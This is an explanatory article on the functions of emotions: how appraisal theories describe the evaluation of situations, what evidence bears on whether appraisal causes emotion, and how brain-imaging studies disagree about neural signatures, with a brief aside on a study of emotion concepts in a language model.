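# What Emotions Do: Appraising Situations in Context and Reorganising Processing Across Mind and Body

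## Emotions and the idea that they have functions

Emotions are episodes, such as fear, anger, disgust or joy, in which a person or animal responds to something that matters to it with changes in thought, body and behaviour. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers have never agreed on a definition. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (2020), a review of research on humans and animals, cites a count of 92 definitions from scientists in the field, plus nine sceptical statements. Of the 100 animal researchers asked to define emotion in the survey in *Animal emotions and consciousness* (2024), 81 did so, and their definitions combined different elements.

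The psychologists Dacher Keltner and James Gross give a serviceable definition in *Functional Accounts of Emotions* (1999). They define an emotion as a fairly short, biologically based pattern of perception, experience, physiology, action and communication that arises in response to a particular physical or social challenge or opportunity. Their main interest was in what such patterns are for. That question can't be answered clearly without first establishing what counts as an emotion and what "for" means.

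### The parts of an episode

A person walking alone at night hears a rustle in the bushes beside the path. The walker takes the sound as a possible threat, perhaps one that would be hard to escape. The heart speeds up, the eyes widen, the legs are ready to run, and the walker feels dread. Researchers call these the components of the episode. Appraisal is the evaluation, often automatic, of what a situation means for one's concerns and what one can do about it. The other components are bodily change, expression, feeling, and an action tendency, a readiness for one kind of action, in this case flight.

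Lists of an emotion's components vary a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), using the example of a hiker's fear of a grizzly bear, counts the focusing of attention as a separate, mental component. Accounts differ more on how closely the components change together. The psychologist Klaus Scherer, whom the encyclopedia quotes, defines an emotion as an episode of "interrelated, synchronized changes" in all or most of five subsystems of the organism. The 2020 review describes the changes only as loosely coordinated.

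The state as a whole can also be described by its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its arousal, which is how activated it is. The walker's fear is unpleasant and high in arousal. Sadness is also unpleasant, but low in arousal. The psychologist James Russell calls the blend of valence and arousal "core affect", and theorists who build on Russell's work hold that people are always in some state of it, even when nothing emotional is happening. Valence and arousal cannot fully describe an emotion, since fear and anger are different emotions but both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

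### Reflexes, moods and feelings

A reflex is a fixed response to an immediate stimulus. If the rustle makes the walker flinch, the flinch is much the same whatever the walker believes about the bushes. Fear is more flexible. The walker might run, freeze or shout, and the fear fades if a cat comes out.

Sea slugs that have learned to expect something unpleasant pull in the head and siphon, release ink, move away and eat less, which looks much like conditioned fear in a mammal. But Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* that defensive behaviour alone is no evidence of an emotional state. They look for a cluster of properties, including persistence after the stimulus has gone, intensity that scales with the stimulus, and coordination across the whole animal.

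A mood lasts longer than an emotion, is usually weaker and lacks a specific trigger. Someone who has been on edge all evening is in an anxious mood, whereas the walker's fear starts with the rustle and is about whatever is in the bushes. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, describe emotion as "more sustained than a reflex, more bounded than a mood". But duration alone doesn't distinguish emotions from moods, since grief can last a long time and still be about one person. Some philosophers think that moods have an object too, namely the whole world.

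Whether hunger and thirst are emotions is also disputed. Keltner and Gross classed them as drives, which regulate the body's internal condition, whereas emotions regulate a creature's dealings with its surroundings. Some evolutionary psychologists now group hunger and pain with fear, because all three coordinate mind, body and behaviour to deal with a problem. Defining emotions by what they do is likely to change which states count as emotions.

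A feeling is the conscious experience in an emotion, one of several components, but the word also covers experiences that aren't emotional. *Feeling and Thinking about It Are Two Different Things* (2022) gives the example of eating a banana, which feels like something without being emotional. Whether an emotion can occur with no feeling at all is contested. Baciadonna and colleagues separate emotion from feeling, partly because stimuli too faint to reach awareness can trigger emotions, while *Conscious experience and emotion* (2026) makes consciousness part of the definition of emotion. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust compares emotion with memory. For a person, remembering is an experience, but a laptop's memory is only a capacity to store and retrieve information. Most research on what emotions do likewise treats emotion as a capacity, without requiring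 that it be experienced. That is a choice of method, and it leaves open whether the feeling itself contributes to what emotions do.

All these distinctions come from a particular scientific culture. The psychologist Kristen Lindquist reports in *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain* (2026) that the Hadza of Tanzania, by contrast, describe emotions as bodily pain, tension and changes of temperature, tied to an immediate need such as avoiding an elephant. In their account, the situation rather than the emotion produces the behaviour. Their example is a reason to treat the idea that fear makes people run as a hypothesis, even though English speakers find it obvious.

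### Two senses of "function"

Biologists and philosophers use "function" in two main ways, which are easy to confuse. A trait's selected-effect function is the effect for which natural selection kept it. Its causal-role function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Pumping blood is the heart's function in both senses. The heart also makes a thumping sound that helps doctors diagnose disease, but natural selection did not keep hearts because of that sound.

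The difference has caused trouble outside psychology. In *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014) criticised ENCODE, a project to catalogue the functional parts of the human genome, for announcing that more than 80% of the genome has a "biochemical function". ENCODE had shown causal roles only in an extremely loose sense. Its investigators took this to disprove the old idea that most of the genome is junk, but on the critics' reading, that idea is about whether the DNA was selected for what it does.

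People can make the same mistake about emotion. Suppose an experimenter frightens people and finds that they notice threats faster. This result shows that fear plays a causal role, but not that fear evolved because it helps people notice threats faster, or that doing so benefits anyone.

Causal-role claims are the easier kind to support. They require identifying a system and one of its capacities, and showing, ideally through an intervention, that a part contributes to that capacity. All the evidence can come from the present, and the system need not be alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) explains that the philosopher Robert Cummins's version applies to a car's pistons as well as to the heart. But his version doesn't allow for malfunction. If a hole in the septum stops a heart from circulating enough blood, that heart lacks the function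 on Cummins's view. A causal role also doesn't imply a benefit, since a part can contribute to disease or death.

A selected-effect claim also explains why the trait exists and provides a standard by which the leaking heart is failing at something. A psychiatrist who calls a panic attack a malfunction of fear needs this sense of function, or something close to it. However, nobody can directly observe the past selection that the claim depends on.

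The usual method is therefore indirect. Al-Shawaf, Lewis and Acevedo (2026), in *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, argue that a hypothesis about why an emotion evolved should predict how it works today. If disgust evolved to guard against infection, it should be stronger towards likely sources of disease and weaker when the source is one's own child, and studies have found both. If shame evolved to manage the threat of losing other people's esteem, it should depend more on what others will think than on what one thinks of oneself. It does, and people can feel shame even when they have done nothing wrong. Such results can rule out rival accounts of how an emotion works. They are weaker evidence about its history, because upbringing could also make shame sensitive to other people's opinions.

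Neither sense of function implies that an emotion helps every time. Suppose that the harm to the walker, counting effort and risk, is 1 unit for running from the rustle and 100 for standing still beside a real attacker, and that running always works. Then running is the better policy whenever the chance of an attacker is above 1 in 100. Just above that threshold, about 99 in every 100 flights are from a cat or the wind. The walker may fall and break a wrist on one of them, but the fear has still served its function. Al-Shawaf and colleagues count such a "better-safe-than-sorry" bias among the confirmed predictions about disgust.

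Emotions can also cause harm through side effects. Keltner and Gross say that anger plausibly leads to parking tickets and higher phone bills, neither of which has anything to do with its function. A response that suited ancestral conditions may also suit modern ones badly. They therefore claim only that "most emotions have a functional basis most of the time".

### From survival problems to two functions

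Western thought long treated emotions mainly as a nuisance. The Stoics wanted emotions to have as little influence as possible, and some early psychologists thought emotions disorganised behaviour. Keltner and Gross compare this tradition with two others. One, which has traces in Darwin and Freud, holds that emotions served our ancestors but fit present life poorly. The other, which Keltner and Gross defend, holds that emotions solve problems people still have. In *Evolutionary explanations of emotions*, Nesse (1990) had already described emotions as specialised states that raise fitness in specific situations, and had matched subtypes of fear to different kinds of threat.

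Keltner and Gross treat emotions as solutions to problems of physical survival and social life, such as avoiding attack, forming attachments and maintaining cooperation. Anger serves to restore just relations, and embarrassment serves to appease others. They use "function" in a historical sense, but the history can be cultural as well as evolutionary. This lets them bring together theorists who otherwise agree on little. They also distinguish the levels at which emotions function. An emotion may organise processes within one organism, shape an interaction between two people, or help hold a group together.

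They recognise that explaining behaviour by its later benefits risks circularity, and they list better methods. Experimenters can switch emotion systems on or off, measure how other people react to an emotional display, or study people with disordered emotions. One of their examples, from research on social outcomes, suggests how hard it is to establish a function. Romantic partners who feel less jealousy are more likely to break up. This could be because jealousy protects a relationship, but the finding fits equally well with people feeling less jealous over partners they care less about.

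Gross returned to the subject in 2026, with Amit Goldenberg, in response to a claim about an AI model. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, had reported that the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses "functional emotions", meaning emotion-like expression and behaviour driven by the model's internal representations of emotion concepts. The paper did not claim that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross took their standard for judging the report from biology.

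They argue that emotions have two core functions. The first is "the context-sensitive interpretation of situations". The same event can frighten one person, excite another and leave a third indifferent because they appraise it differently. The second is to reorganise processing across several systems in response to that interpretation. When a walker becomes afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up, motivation shifts towards escape and the body prepares, and these changes last long enough to shape an episode of behaviour. In their view, an emotion does not require facial expression, bodily arousal or conscious feeling. Their assessment of the model was mixed.

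This is a causal-role claim, although Goldenberg and Gross do not say so. They allow that a crowd can have a collective fear if its shared attention narrows and its decisions accelerate, and they would accept a machine on the same terms. Settling whether a crowd or a machine qualifies would require evidence that the state, while it lasts, changes how the rest of the system works, rather than evidence about natural selection. Compared with the 1999 account, the claim also focuses on what happens inside the system, with little about communication.

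In describing the second function, Goldenberg and Gross say that narrowed attention and faster decisions are part of the emotion rather than consequences of it. If so, a state that reorganised nothing would by definition not be an emotion, and no experiment could show that emotions lack this function. The empirical question is whether the episodes people ordinarily call fear or anger involve these changes. Their paper is a short commentary with eleven references, so evidence that they do has to come from elsewhere.

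### Four families of theory

Appraisal theories, which Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus pioneered around the 1960s, emphasise interpretation. They hold that different evaluations of a situation produce different emotions. Evolutionary theories emphasise reorganisation. They treat each emotion as an adaptation to a recurring problem, and many now describe it as a program that coordinates other systems, though interpretation is needed to start the right program. Constructionist theories, such as Lindquist's, also emphasise interpretation, but as a form of prediction. They hold that the brain assembles each episode from general ingredients, including valence, arousal and concepts learned from one's culture. A concept such as "fear" helps the brain anticipate what will happen and ready the body for it. Motivational theories emphasise reorganisation, especially of action, and identify emotions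 with states of readiness to act. In Nico Frijda's version, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it, these states tend to interrupt whatever else a person is doing.

The families overlap. Lazarus, for example, counted an action tendency among the parts of an emotion. They disagree most sharply about causes. In most evolutionary and motivational theories, fear makes the walker's heart race and attention narrow. Many constructionists deny that any such inner cause exists. They think the racing heart, the narrowed attention and the dread arise from processes that are not specific to fear, and that "fear" is the name for the combination.

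## How a situation is appraised, and whether appraisal causes the emotion

Appraisal theorists say the walker's evaluation of the rustle causes the emotion. Their view combines the claim that particular appraisals occur with particular emotions with the claim that the appraisals cause those emotions. Psychologists have a great deal of evidence for the first claim and much less for the second.

Testing either claim requires a list of what an appraisal contains. Klaus Scherer's component process model has an unusually detailed one. *A systems approach to appraisal mechanisms in emotion* (Sander, Grandjean and Scherer, 2005) lists thirteen checks that together establish whether an event is relevant, what it implies, whether the person can cope with it, and how it fits with personal and social standards. Every check concerns the event as the person sees it, so a mistaken appraisal works the same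 way as a correct one.

### The thirteen checks

Relevance is appraised first, beginning with a check for novelty. A sound is novel to the extent that it is sudden, unfamiliar or unpredictable, and a novel sound makes the walker orient. The heart slows for a moment, the skin conducts electricity slightly better, the senses turn towards the source, and whatever the walker was thinking about loses priority. The second check is for intrinsic pleasantness, which is whether the stimulus is pleasant in itself, whatever the person currently wants. Chocolate is intrinsically pleasant even to someone on a diet. If the stimulus is unpleasant, orienting gives way to defence: the heart speeds up, the body turns away and the feeling becomes negative. The third check weighs the event against the person's goals and needs, so a threat to life counts for more than the threat of missing a meal. Sander and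 colleagues admit that this weighing was "rather badly understood" when they wrote.

Some researchers suspect that the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that others describe as a fear module, helps detect relevance. It responds to frightened faces, but also to amusing films, pleasant tastes and, in sleeping people, the sound of their own name.

They illustrate the later checks with a flowerpot that hits someone on the head. To work out what the event implies, the victim makes five checks: who or what sent the pot and why, how likely another one is, how far the event departs from what the victim expected, whether it gets in the way of anything the victim wants, and how urgent a response is. Some of these judgements can vary independently. A person whose partner habitually throws pots won't find the event surprising but is still worse off. Urgency has the most direct bodily effect.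 When an important goal is in danger and delay would make matters worse, readiness to act rises at once, and so does activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for exertion.

Coping potential consists of control, power and adjustment. Control is whether any person or animal could influence the event, and power is whether this particular person could. Nobody controls a hurricane. A partner's pot-throwing can be controlled in principle, though perhaps not by the person standing under the window. Someone with no power may still be able to adjust, which in this example means accepting that a pot will occasionally hit them.

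Distinguishing unpleasant emotions in the model requires both control and power, which researchers often conflate. Gentsch, Grandjean and Scherer (2015), in *Appraisals Generate Specific Configurations of Facial Muscle Movements in a Gambling Task*, describe sadness as low in control and power, and anger as high in both. Fear combines high control with low power, because somebody could stop the threat but the frightened person can't. The model links low power to raised eyebrows and to flight or submission.

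The last two checks compare the event with the person's own standards and with those of the group. Throwing pots at a spouse might cause less indignation where it is a long-standing custom. These checks matter most for emotions about conduct. A person who feels guilt judges that they caused the event and that their act fell far short of their own standards.

Scherer sees fear and anger as common profiles of appraisal results that languages name with a single word, not as built-in programs. He calls them "modal emotions" and allows for nearly as many emotions as there are combinations of appraisal results and responses. Neighbouring emotions may differ only by degree. Fear and worry, for example, are both predicted to involve an obstructed goal, but the profile for fear includes high suddenness, very high urgency and very low power, while the one for worry includes low suddenness, medium urgency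 and low power.

### Why the order is supposed to matter

In Scherer's model, the groups of checks finish in a fixed order: relevance, implications, coping, standards. Relevance comes first because working out causes and options takes time and effort, and an organism that did so for every minor change around it would have little time for anything else. The order is also logical, since people can't judge whether they can cope with a situation until they know what it involves.

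Sander and colleagues expect the brain to run all the checks at the same time. The sequence is the order in which the checks produce results firm enough to trigger commands to the heart, face and muscles. They also expect appraisal to repeat for as long as the event lasts, which is how the walker goes from dread to relief when the cat comes out.

The order of appraisals matters to the emotion because each appraisal result changes the body, adding to the changes made by earlier results. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* applies this to fearful expressions. Novelty raises the eyebrows and upper eyelids and opens the mouth, appraising a goal as in danger then lowers the brows and tightens the lips, and appraising one's power as low stretches the lips. If this is right, a fearful expression builds up in stages, whereas on the older view that each basic emotion has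 its own innate program, the movements should appear together.

The parts of an appraisal should arrive within a second or so, too fast for anyone to report, so Scherer's group has looked for them in brain waves and in the electrical activity of facial muscles. Grandjean and Scherer (2008), in *Unpacking the Cognitive Architecture of Emotion Processes*, reported two studies using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. Different checks had different EEG correlates, and their results came one after another. The data fitted the idea that checks for novelty and pleasantness are automatic and unconscious, while judging whether an event helps or harms a goal takes more effort. Van Peer, Grandjean and Scherer (2014), in *Sequential unfolding of appraisals*, found that the brain first evaluated novelty and then evaluated novelty and pleasantness jointly, which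 suggests that an earlier check doesn't simply end when the next one begins.

In earlier experiments summarised by Gentsch and colleagues, novelty raised the eyebrows after about 100 milliseconds, unpleasant stimuli produced a frown after about 400 to 700, and events that obstructed a goal produced one after about 800 to 1,000. Their own two experiments extended the sequence to coping. Players in a gambling game learned at the same moment whether they had won, lost or broken even and how much power they had. Winning or losing began to affect facial muscles about 600 milliseconds after this feedback, and power after about 800. The results for control were inconclusive.

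Goal effects appear before power effects, as predicted, but the 200-millisecond gap is small. It is no larger than the difference between this study's estimate for goal effects and earlier estimates, so only comparisons within the same experiment mean much. The order also doesn't show that judging power depends on judging the outcome, since players may simply take longer to work out their power from the feedback. A better test would delay the news about winning or losing and see whether the power effect was delayed too, as it should be if the second judgement needs the first. Appraisal theorists disagree about the sequence. In *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, Ellsworth and Scherer (2003) present it as an open question whether the order is always the same and whether every check has to occur.

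### One rustle, three people

Suppose three people hear the same rustle on the same path. The first is alone and has heard about a recent mugging. The second, who is large and confident, believes local teenagers are hiding in the bushes again to frighten people. The third has been hoping to see a badger. The table gives each person made-up ratings from 0 to 10 on five checks.

| Check | First person | Second person | Third person |
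|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Relevance to goals | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Harm to goals | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Power to deal with it | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Breach of social norms | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| **Emotion** | **Fear** | **Anger** | **Curiosity** |

All three stop and listen, because the sound is equally novel to each. The third person differs from the others mainly in expecting no harm. The first two differ in power and, to a lesser extent, in the breach of norms. If the first person saw three giggling fourteen-year-olds, the power rating would jump and the fear could turn to anger within a second or two. One person can also pass through all three states. In *Appraisal Theory* (2013), the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth borrows an example from Darwin in which someone who hears a faint, unidentifiable noise may move gradually from interest to apprehension to annoyance at the interruption.

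The table doesn't show how the ratings combine, and nobody has settled that. The simplest rule is to average them, but multiplying them gives more sensible results here. If helplessness is 10 minus power, and fear is the average of harm and helplessness, the first person scores 9 for fear. But a badger-watcher with a broken leg, whose harm and power ratings are both 1, scores 5, which is too high for someone who faces so little harm. Multiplying harm by helplessness and dividing by 10 gives 8.1 for the first person and 0.9 for the injured badger-watcher. Sander and colleagues likewise expect that in most rules the weight of one check will depend on the result of another, because an ability to cope matters less when everything is going to plan.

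Gentsch and colleagues found similar interactions. Wins and losses affected players' faces differently when power was high, but not when it was low. The fear formula would produce a different pattern, so a single rule is unlikely to hold for every emotion and every muscle.

### Other lists of appraisals

Competing lists overlap a good deal with Scherer's. In 1985, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth proposed eight dimensions and asked people to rate remembered episodes of 15 emotions on them. The ratings fell along six: pleasantness, anticipated effort, attention, certainty, human agency (whether oneself or someone else was responsible) and situational control (whether people or impersonal circumstances were in charge). Pleasantness explained most of the variation across all 15 emotions but did little to separate one unpleasant emotion from another. Agency did separate them, as people blamed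 others when angry, themselves when guilty and circumstances when sad.

Ira Roseman's theory has fewer dimensions, and it names an emotion for each combination of them. Roseman, Spindel and Jose tested the 1984 version on 16 emotions in *Appraisals of Emotion-Eliciting Events* (1990). That version's dimensions include whether an event fits the person's motives, how certain the outcome is, who or what caused it, and whether the person is weak or strong. Scherer regards these four as equivalent to four of his own checks. The dimension distinctive to Roseman's theory is whether the person was seeking a reward or trying to avoid a punishment. Getting the reward brings joy and avoiding the punishment brings relief, even if the two outcomes are equally welcome.

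The theorists therefore differ mainly in how finely they divide appraisals. Scherer separates control from power and novelty from pleasantness, and arranges them all in a sequence. Smith and Ellsworth count effort and attention as appraisals, whereas Scherer might see them as responses to an appraisal. Fine divisions are hard to confirm by asking people. Smith and Ellsworth expected responsibility for an event and control over it to be separate dimensions, but their participants kept merging the two. They are logically distinct, since a driver who forgets the handbrake on a hill is responsible for what follows but soon has no control over it.

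Appraisal theories sometimes directly contradict each other. Roseman held that guilt follows from events that go against a person's motives, whereas Scherer predicted that it follows from events that further them, presumably because the guilty person often gained something from the misdeed.

### Which appraisals go with which emotions

Yeo and Ong (2024), in *Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions*, combined 2,634 effect sizes from 309 studies, covering 47 appraisals and 63 emotions. Of the links that earlier theorists had predicted, 75.0% were statistically significant, with a mean correlation of .33. The results for guilt supported Roseman's view over competing ones, as people reported less guilt the more an event helped their goals (a correlation of −.29).

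A correlation of .33 means that an appraisal accounts for about 11% of the variation in an emotion's strength. That is respectable for a single rating, but other appraisals, measurement error and other factors account for the rest. The link is also less specific than it looks, because Yeo and Ong found many significant links that nobody had predicted, and their mean correlation of .27 is not much weaker. Comparing the results for anger and fear shows one reason for this.

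| Appraisal | Correlation with anger | Correlation with fear |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is pleasant | −.42 | −.40 |
| It matters to my goals | .25 | .27 |
| It will take effort | .23 | .22 |
| Something is in my way | .48 | .33 |
| It is harmful | .38 | .53 |
| I have control over it | −.11 | −.30 |
| Someone else is responsible | .37 | .07 (not significant) |

Most of these appraisals go with both emotions to a similar degree, so they indicate that something bad and important is happening but not which unpleasant emotion will result. Holding someone else responsible is the clear exception, as Smith and Ellsworth found. Some predictions failed altogether. Anger was not reliably related to whether the other person acted intentionally (.08), although several theories, including Scherer's, give intention a part in it. Ellsworth had remarked in 2013 that some people get angry at a dog or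 a baby that gets in their way. She thought appraisal theories could identify "the right branch of the emotional tree, but not … the right twig".

Much of this research relies on people's reports of their own appraisals, often from memory. Somebody who remembers being angry may reconstruct the appraisal from general knowledge about anger, so the correlation between appraisal and emotion may reflect what people believe about emotions rather than how emotions arise. Roseman and colleagues raised this problem about studies of hypothetical or typical events. They also objected that Smith and Ellsworth had asked what people thought *during* the emotion. Someone who is ashamed may expect to spend much effort repairing the damage, but the shame more plausibly caused that expectation than resulted from it. Roseman and colleagues had their own participants rate the event that had caused a real emotion,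 which helps, though the ratings still came from memory.

To avoid relying on memory, Smith and Ellsworth asked students about their current emotions before a mid-term exam and again when the grades came out. Most students reported blends of emotions, and the appraisal patterns resembled those in the recall study, with some parts missing. Anger was still associated with unpleasantness and blaming others, but no longer with certainty or effort, so memory had apparently simplified the experience of anger.

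Defenders of appraisal theory often argue that appraisal is usually automatic, and that nobody supposes people ask themselves thirteen questions. This answers the complaint that the theory is absurdly intellectual, but it weakens the case for self-report. If most appraisal happens outside awareness, people can't report it directly, and their questionnaire answers are at best informed guesses. Facial and EEG evidence therefore matters more than its small quantity might suggest.

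### What happens when the appraisal changes

To find out whether appraisal causes emotion, an experimenter needs to change the appraisal while keeping the event the same. Joseph Speisman, Richard Lazarus and colleagues came close to this in 1964 by showing people a distressing film of a genital-cutting rite among Aboriginal Australians with different soundtracks. One commentary emphasised the pain and danger, another denied that the boys were suffering, and a third described the custom with an anthropologist's detachment. Viewers who heard the denial or the detached commentary showed weaker stress reactions, as measured by skin conductance, than those who heard about the pain. *The self control of emotional reactions to stressful film (1972)* treats this experiment and several later ones as demonstrations that changing a viewer's appraisal of a film changes the emotional reaction to it.

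Lazarus's group later showed that a denying commentary worked even better when it introduced the film, which helps rule out the explanation that it merely distracted people from the screen. The follow-up also suggested that self-reports can mislead, since people strongly disposed to deny threat reported less disturbance than others but showed more of it physically.

These experiments are the best early evidence that appraisal plays a causal role in emotion, but they have two limitations. First, besides changing appraisal, a soundtrack adds a tone of voice and new information, and it signals how the experimenter expects people to react. Second, the researchers measured how much stress people felt, not which emotion they had. Most of this work was about reducing distress. It shows that interpretation can strengthen or weaken an emotional reaction, but not that it determines whether the reaction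 is fear or anger.

In "Same situation, different emotions" (2007), Matthias Siemer, Iris Mauss and James Gross examined whether appraisals explain which emotion a person feels. Earlier studies had usually compared people whose situations and appraisals both differed, so either could have produced the difference in emotion. Siemer and colleagues put all their participants through the same standardised laboratory situation, and people reacted with a variety of emotions. Their appraisals predicted how strongly they felt each one, and people with similar emotional profiles had made similar appraisals. The situation alone therefore can't explain why one person was angry and another was not. But the experimenters measured the appraisals rather than manipulating them, so a bad mood or a quick temper could have produced both the hostile interpretation and the anger.

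Ellsworth and Smith (1988), in *From Appraisal to Emotion*, asked 240 Stanford students to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted a particular appraisal, such as a time when someone else was responsible or when events were beyond anyone's control, and then to rate what they had felt. The instructions mentioned no specific emotion. Levels of anger, guilt and sadness varied with agency as predicted. Uncertainty, which is central to fear in their theory, did not produce the predicted differences. The procedure shows that emotions can be predicted from appraisals, but the students chose their own memories, so the events differed along with the appraisals.

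Few experiments have tested whether appraisal causes emotion. Yeo and Ong examined 853 links between appraisals and emotions, but could compare experimental with correlational studies for only about seventy of them, and had at most six experiments for any one link. Some studies with a manipulation tested the opposite direction, by inducing an emotion and measuring the appraisal.

One of their comparisons deserves more attention because it bears on the difference between the first two people in the bushes example. In 26 correlational studies, people who felt more personal control were less angry (−.19), although Scherer's profile of hot anger includes high control and power. In four experiments, people with more control were angrier (roughly +.3). More control went with less fear in both kinds of study. One possible explanation is that control affects anger in two opposing ways. In everyday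 life, people with control tend to be in less trouble, so they have less to be angry about. When an experimenter puts everyone in the same trouble, those with control get angry and those without it get scared. This explanation is a guess after the fact, and four experiments are too few to establish it. But the results suggest that the correlational data may be misleading about control, the appraisal the model uses to separate fear from anger.

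### Whether feeling can come before thinking

In 1980 the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued against appraisal theorists that people can like or dislike something before they know what it is. His best-known evidence was that people come to prefer shapes they have seen before, even when they saw them too briefly to tell the old shapes from new ones. If a preference can form without recognition, Zajonc reasoned, then affect doesn't need cognition and may well precede it. Lazarus, who exchanged papers with Zajonc on the matter in the early 1980s, replied that appraisal need not be conscious, deliberate or slow.

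Howard Leventhal and Scherer proposed in 1987 that much of the quarrel was over the words "cognition" and "emotion", and that it was more useful to ask what kind of processing takes place. They distinguished three levels. At the sensory-motor level, the checks are mostly innate, and a loud, sudden sound registers as novel. At the schematic level, the brain compares the event with learned patterns, again largely outside awareness, so a rustle with the rhythm of footsteps registers differently from wind. The conceptual level involves memory, inference and cultural knowledge, as when the walker recalls the news about the mugging and works out how far away the road is. Coping potential means available energy at the first level, a sense of one's own body at the second, and problem-solving ability at the third.

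On this scheme, Zajonc's shapes are not a counterexample, because familiarity is part of Scherer's first check, and a shape can be familiar at the schematic level without the person being able to say so. Zajonc's evidence also concerned simple liking, which requires one or two checks at most. Shame at breaking a promise requires much more, and nobody has shown that it can occur before the person grasps, at some level, that there was a promise.

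But if any process that distinguishes one stimulus from another counts as appraisal, then appraisal precedes emotion by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim can be tested only if appraisal depends on the person as well as the stimulus. The same sound, for example, should affect someone differently if they expect it or have a way to escape. If it doesn't, the response is only a reflex, and calling it a low-level appraisal adds nothing to the explanation.

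Some emotions seem to occur without appraisal. Ellsworth and Scherer accept that brain stimulation, hormones and drugs can produce emotions without any corresponding event, and they treat these cases as exceptions to a general rule. That is reasonable, but the exceptions rule out the strong view that appraisal is necessary for every emotion, leaving the weaker view that emotions usually arise through appraisal.

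### Cause or ingredient

The claim that appraisal causes emotion also faces a logical problem. Most appraisal theorists count appraisal among the components of an emotion. If being afraid partly consists in judging that one is in danger and can't cope, then saying that the judgement causes the fear sounds circular, like saying that being unmarried causes someone to be a bachelor. Yeo and Ong's strongest predicted links for fear, with harm (.53) and threat (.47), may be circular in this way, since it would be odd for someone to report terror but no threat. The links with low control and uncertainty are weaker but more informative, because neither is obviously part of what "fear" means.

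After three decades of work in the field, Ellsworth wrote about whether appraisal is a cause or an ingredient of emotion, "My writings have been unclear on this point because my thoughts are unclear." She thought an ingredient could also be a cause, as water causes a seed to grow into a plant and is also part of the plant. In her view, emotional experience begins with the first appraisal, usually of novelty, and changes as others follow, so appraisal never finishes before emotion starts.

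Asking about each component of an emotion separately avoids the circularity. Whether an appraisal of danger causes fear is partly a matter of definition, but whether it makes the heart speed up, the brows rise or the person run is an empirical question. Gentsch and colleagues tested effects of this kind by setting the outcome of the gamble and the player's power, neither of which is defined in terms of emotion, and recording muscle activity, which doesn't rely on self-report. The automatic levels of appraisal also help avoid the circularity, because an experimenter can define suddenness or familiarity by the stimulus, without reference to what people then feel.

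Emotions can also cause appraisals. Ellsworth and Scherer cite experiments by Dacher Keltner and others in which angry people were more likely to see other people as the cause of new events. Some of the .37 correlation between anger and blaming others must therefore come from anger producing blame. Likewise, the second person on the path, once annoyed by the teenagers, is more likely to think that whoever left a bicycle across the pavement further on did it on purpose.

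## Whether each emotion has its own brain pattern

If fear and anger come from different appraisals, they might also look different in a brain scan. A neural signature is a pattern of brain activity that researchers propose as a reliable mark of one kind of emotion. Goldenberg and Gross doubt that human emotions have signatures. "Variability, rather than consistency, appears to be the norm," they write, and they use this to argue against the claim about Claude. The research is more divided than they suggest. Researchers haven't found a brain region that serves only one emotion, but several teams have found patterns spread across the brain that distinguish emotional states.

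An ideal signature would be consistent, appearing whenever the emotion does, and specific, appearing with no other emotion. Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as an indirect measure of neural activity in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. The older way to look for a signature is to test each voxel or region separately, for example to see whether it is more active when people are afraid than when they are not. The newer way is to train a classifier, a statistical procedure that gives each voxel a weight and adds up the weighted activity to predict which emotion a scan corresponds to.

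A classifier can find differences between emotions that can't be seen in any single region. Suppose one frightened person has an activity level of 5 in region A and 4 in region B, and another has 3 in A and 2 in B. One disgusted person has 4 in A and 5 in B, and another has 2 in A and 3 in B. No cut-off in either region separates fear from disgust, but subtracting B from A gives 1 for both frightened people and −1 for both disgusted people.

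### Searching region by region

Vytal and Hamann (2010), in *Neuroimaging Support for Discrete Neural Correlates of Basic Emotions*, combined 83 brain-imaging studies of fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness. They mapped where the reported peaks of activity for each emotion clustered more than chance would predict. Every emotion had reliable clusters. The largest for fear was in the left amygdala, and the largest for disgust was around the right insula, a fold of cortex involved in sensing the state of the body. Each emotion's map also differed from the other four. An earlier meta-analysis, which divided the brain into only eight sectors, had found no difference between happiness and sadness. Vytal and Hamann found one with their finer method, even when they used only the studies from the earlier analysis.

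Two years later, Lindquist, Wager and colleagues (2012), in *The brain basis of emotion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a largely overlapping set of studies. Every region they found active in one emotion was also active in at least one other. They also separated studies of feeling an emotion from studies of perceiving it in someone else, which Vytal and Hamann had pooled. The amygdala was more consistently active than other regions when people saw signs of fear in others, but not when they were afraid themselves. Among felt emotions, disgust most reliably involved the amygdala. The left insula was more likely to be active in anger than in any other emotion.

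The conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams used different tests. Vytal and Hamann tested whether the map for one emotion differed from the map for another. Their maps for disgust and anger, like their map for fear, contain clusters in the left amygdala, though smaller ones (1,352 and 128 cubic millimetres, compared with 5,616 for fear). Lindquist and colleagues accordingly read the earlier meta-analyses, including Vytal and Hamann's, as showing some consistency but little specificity, in the supplementary materials to their paper.

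A made-up example shows how both can be right. Suppose a region is active in 60% of fear studies and in 30% of studies of each of the other four emotions. With 100 studies of each emotion, the region is active in 60 fear studies and 120 others. A comparison of fear with any other emotion would find a clear difference. But anyone who inferred fear from activity in the region would be wrong two times out of three.

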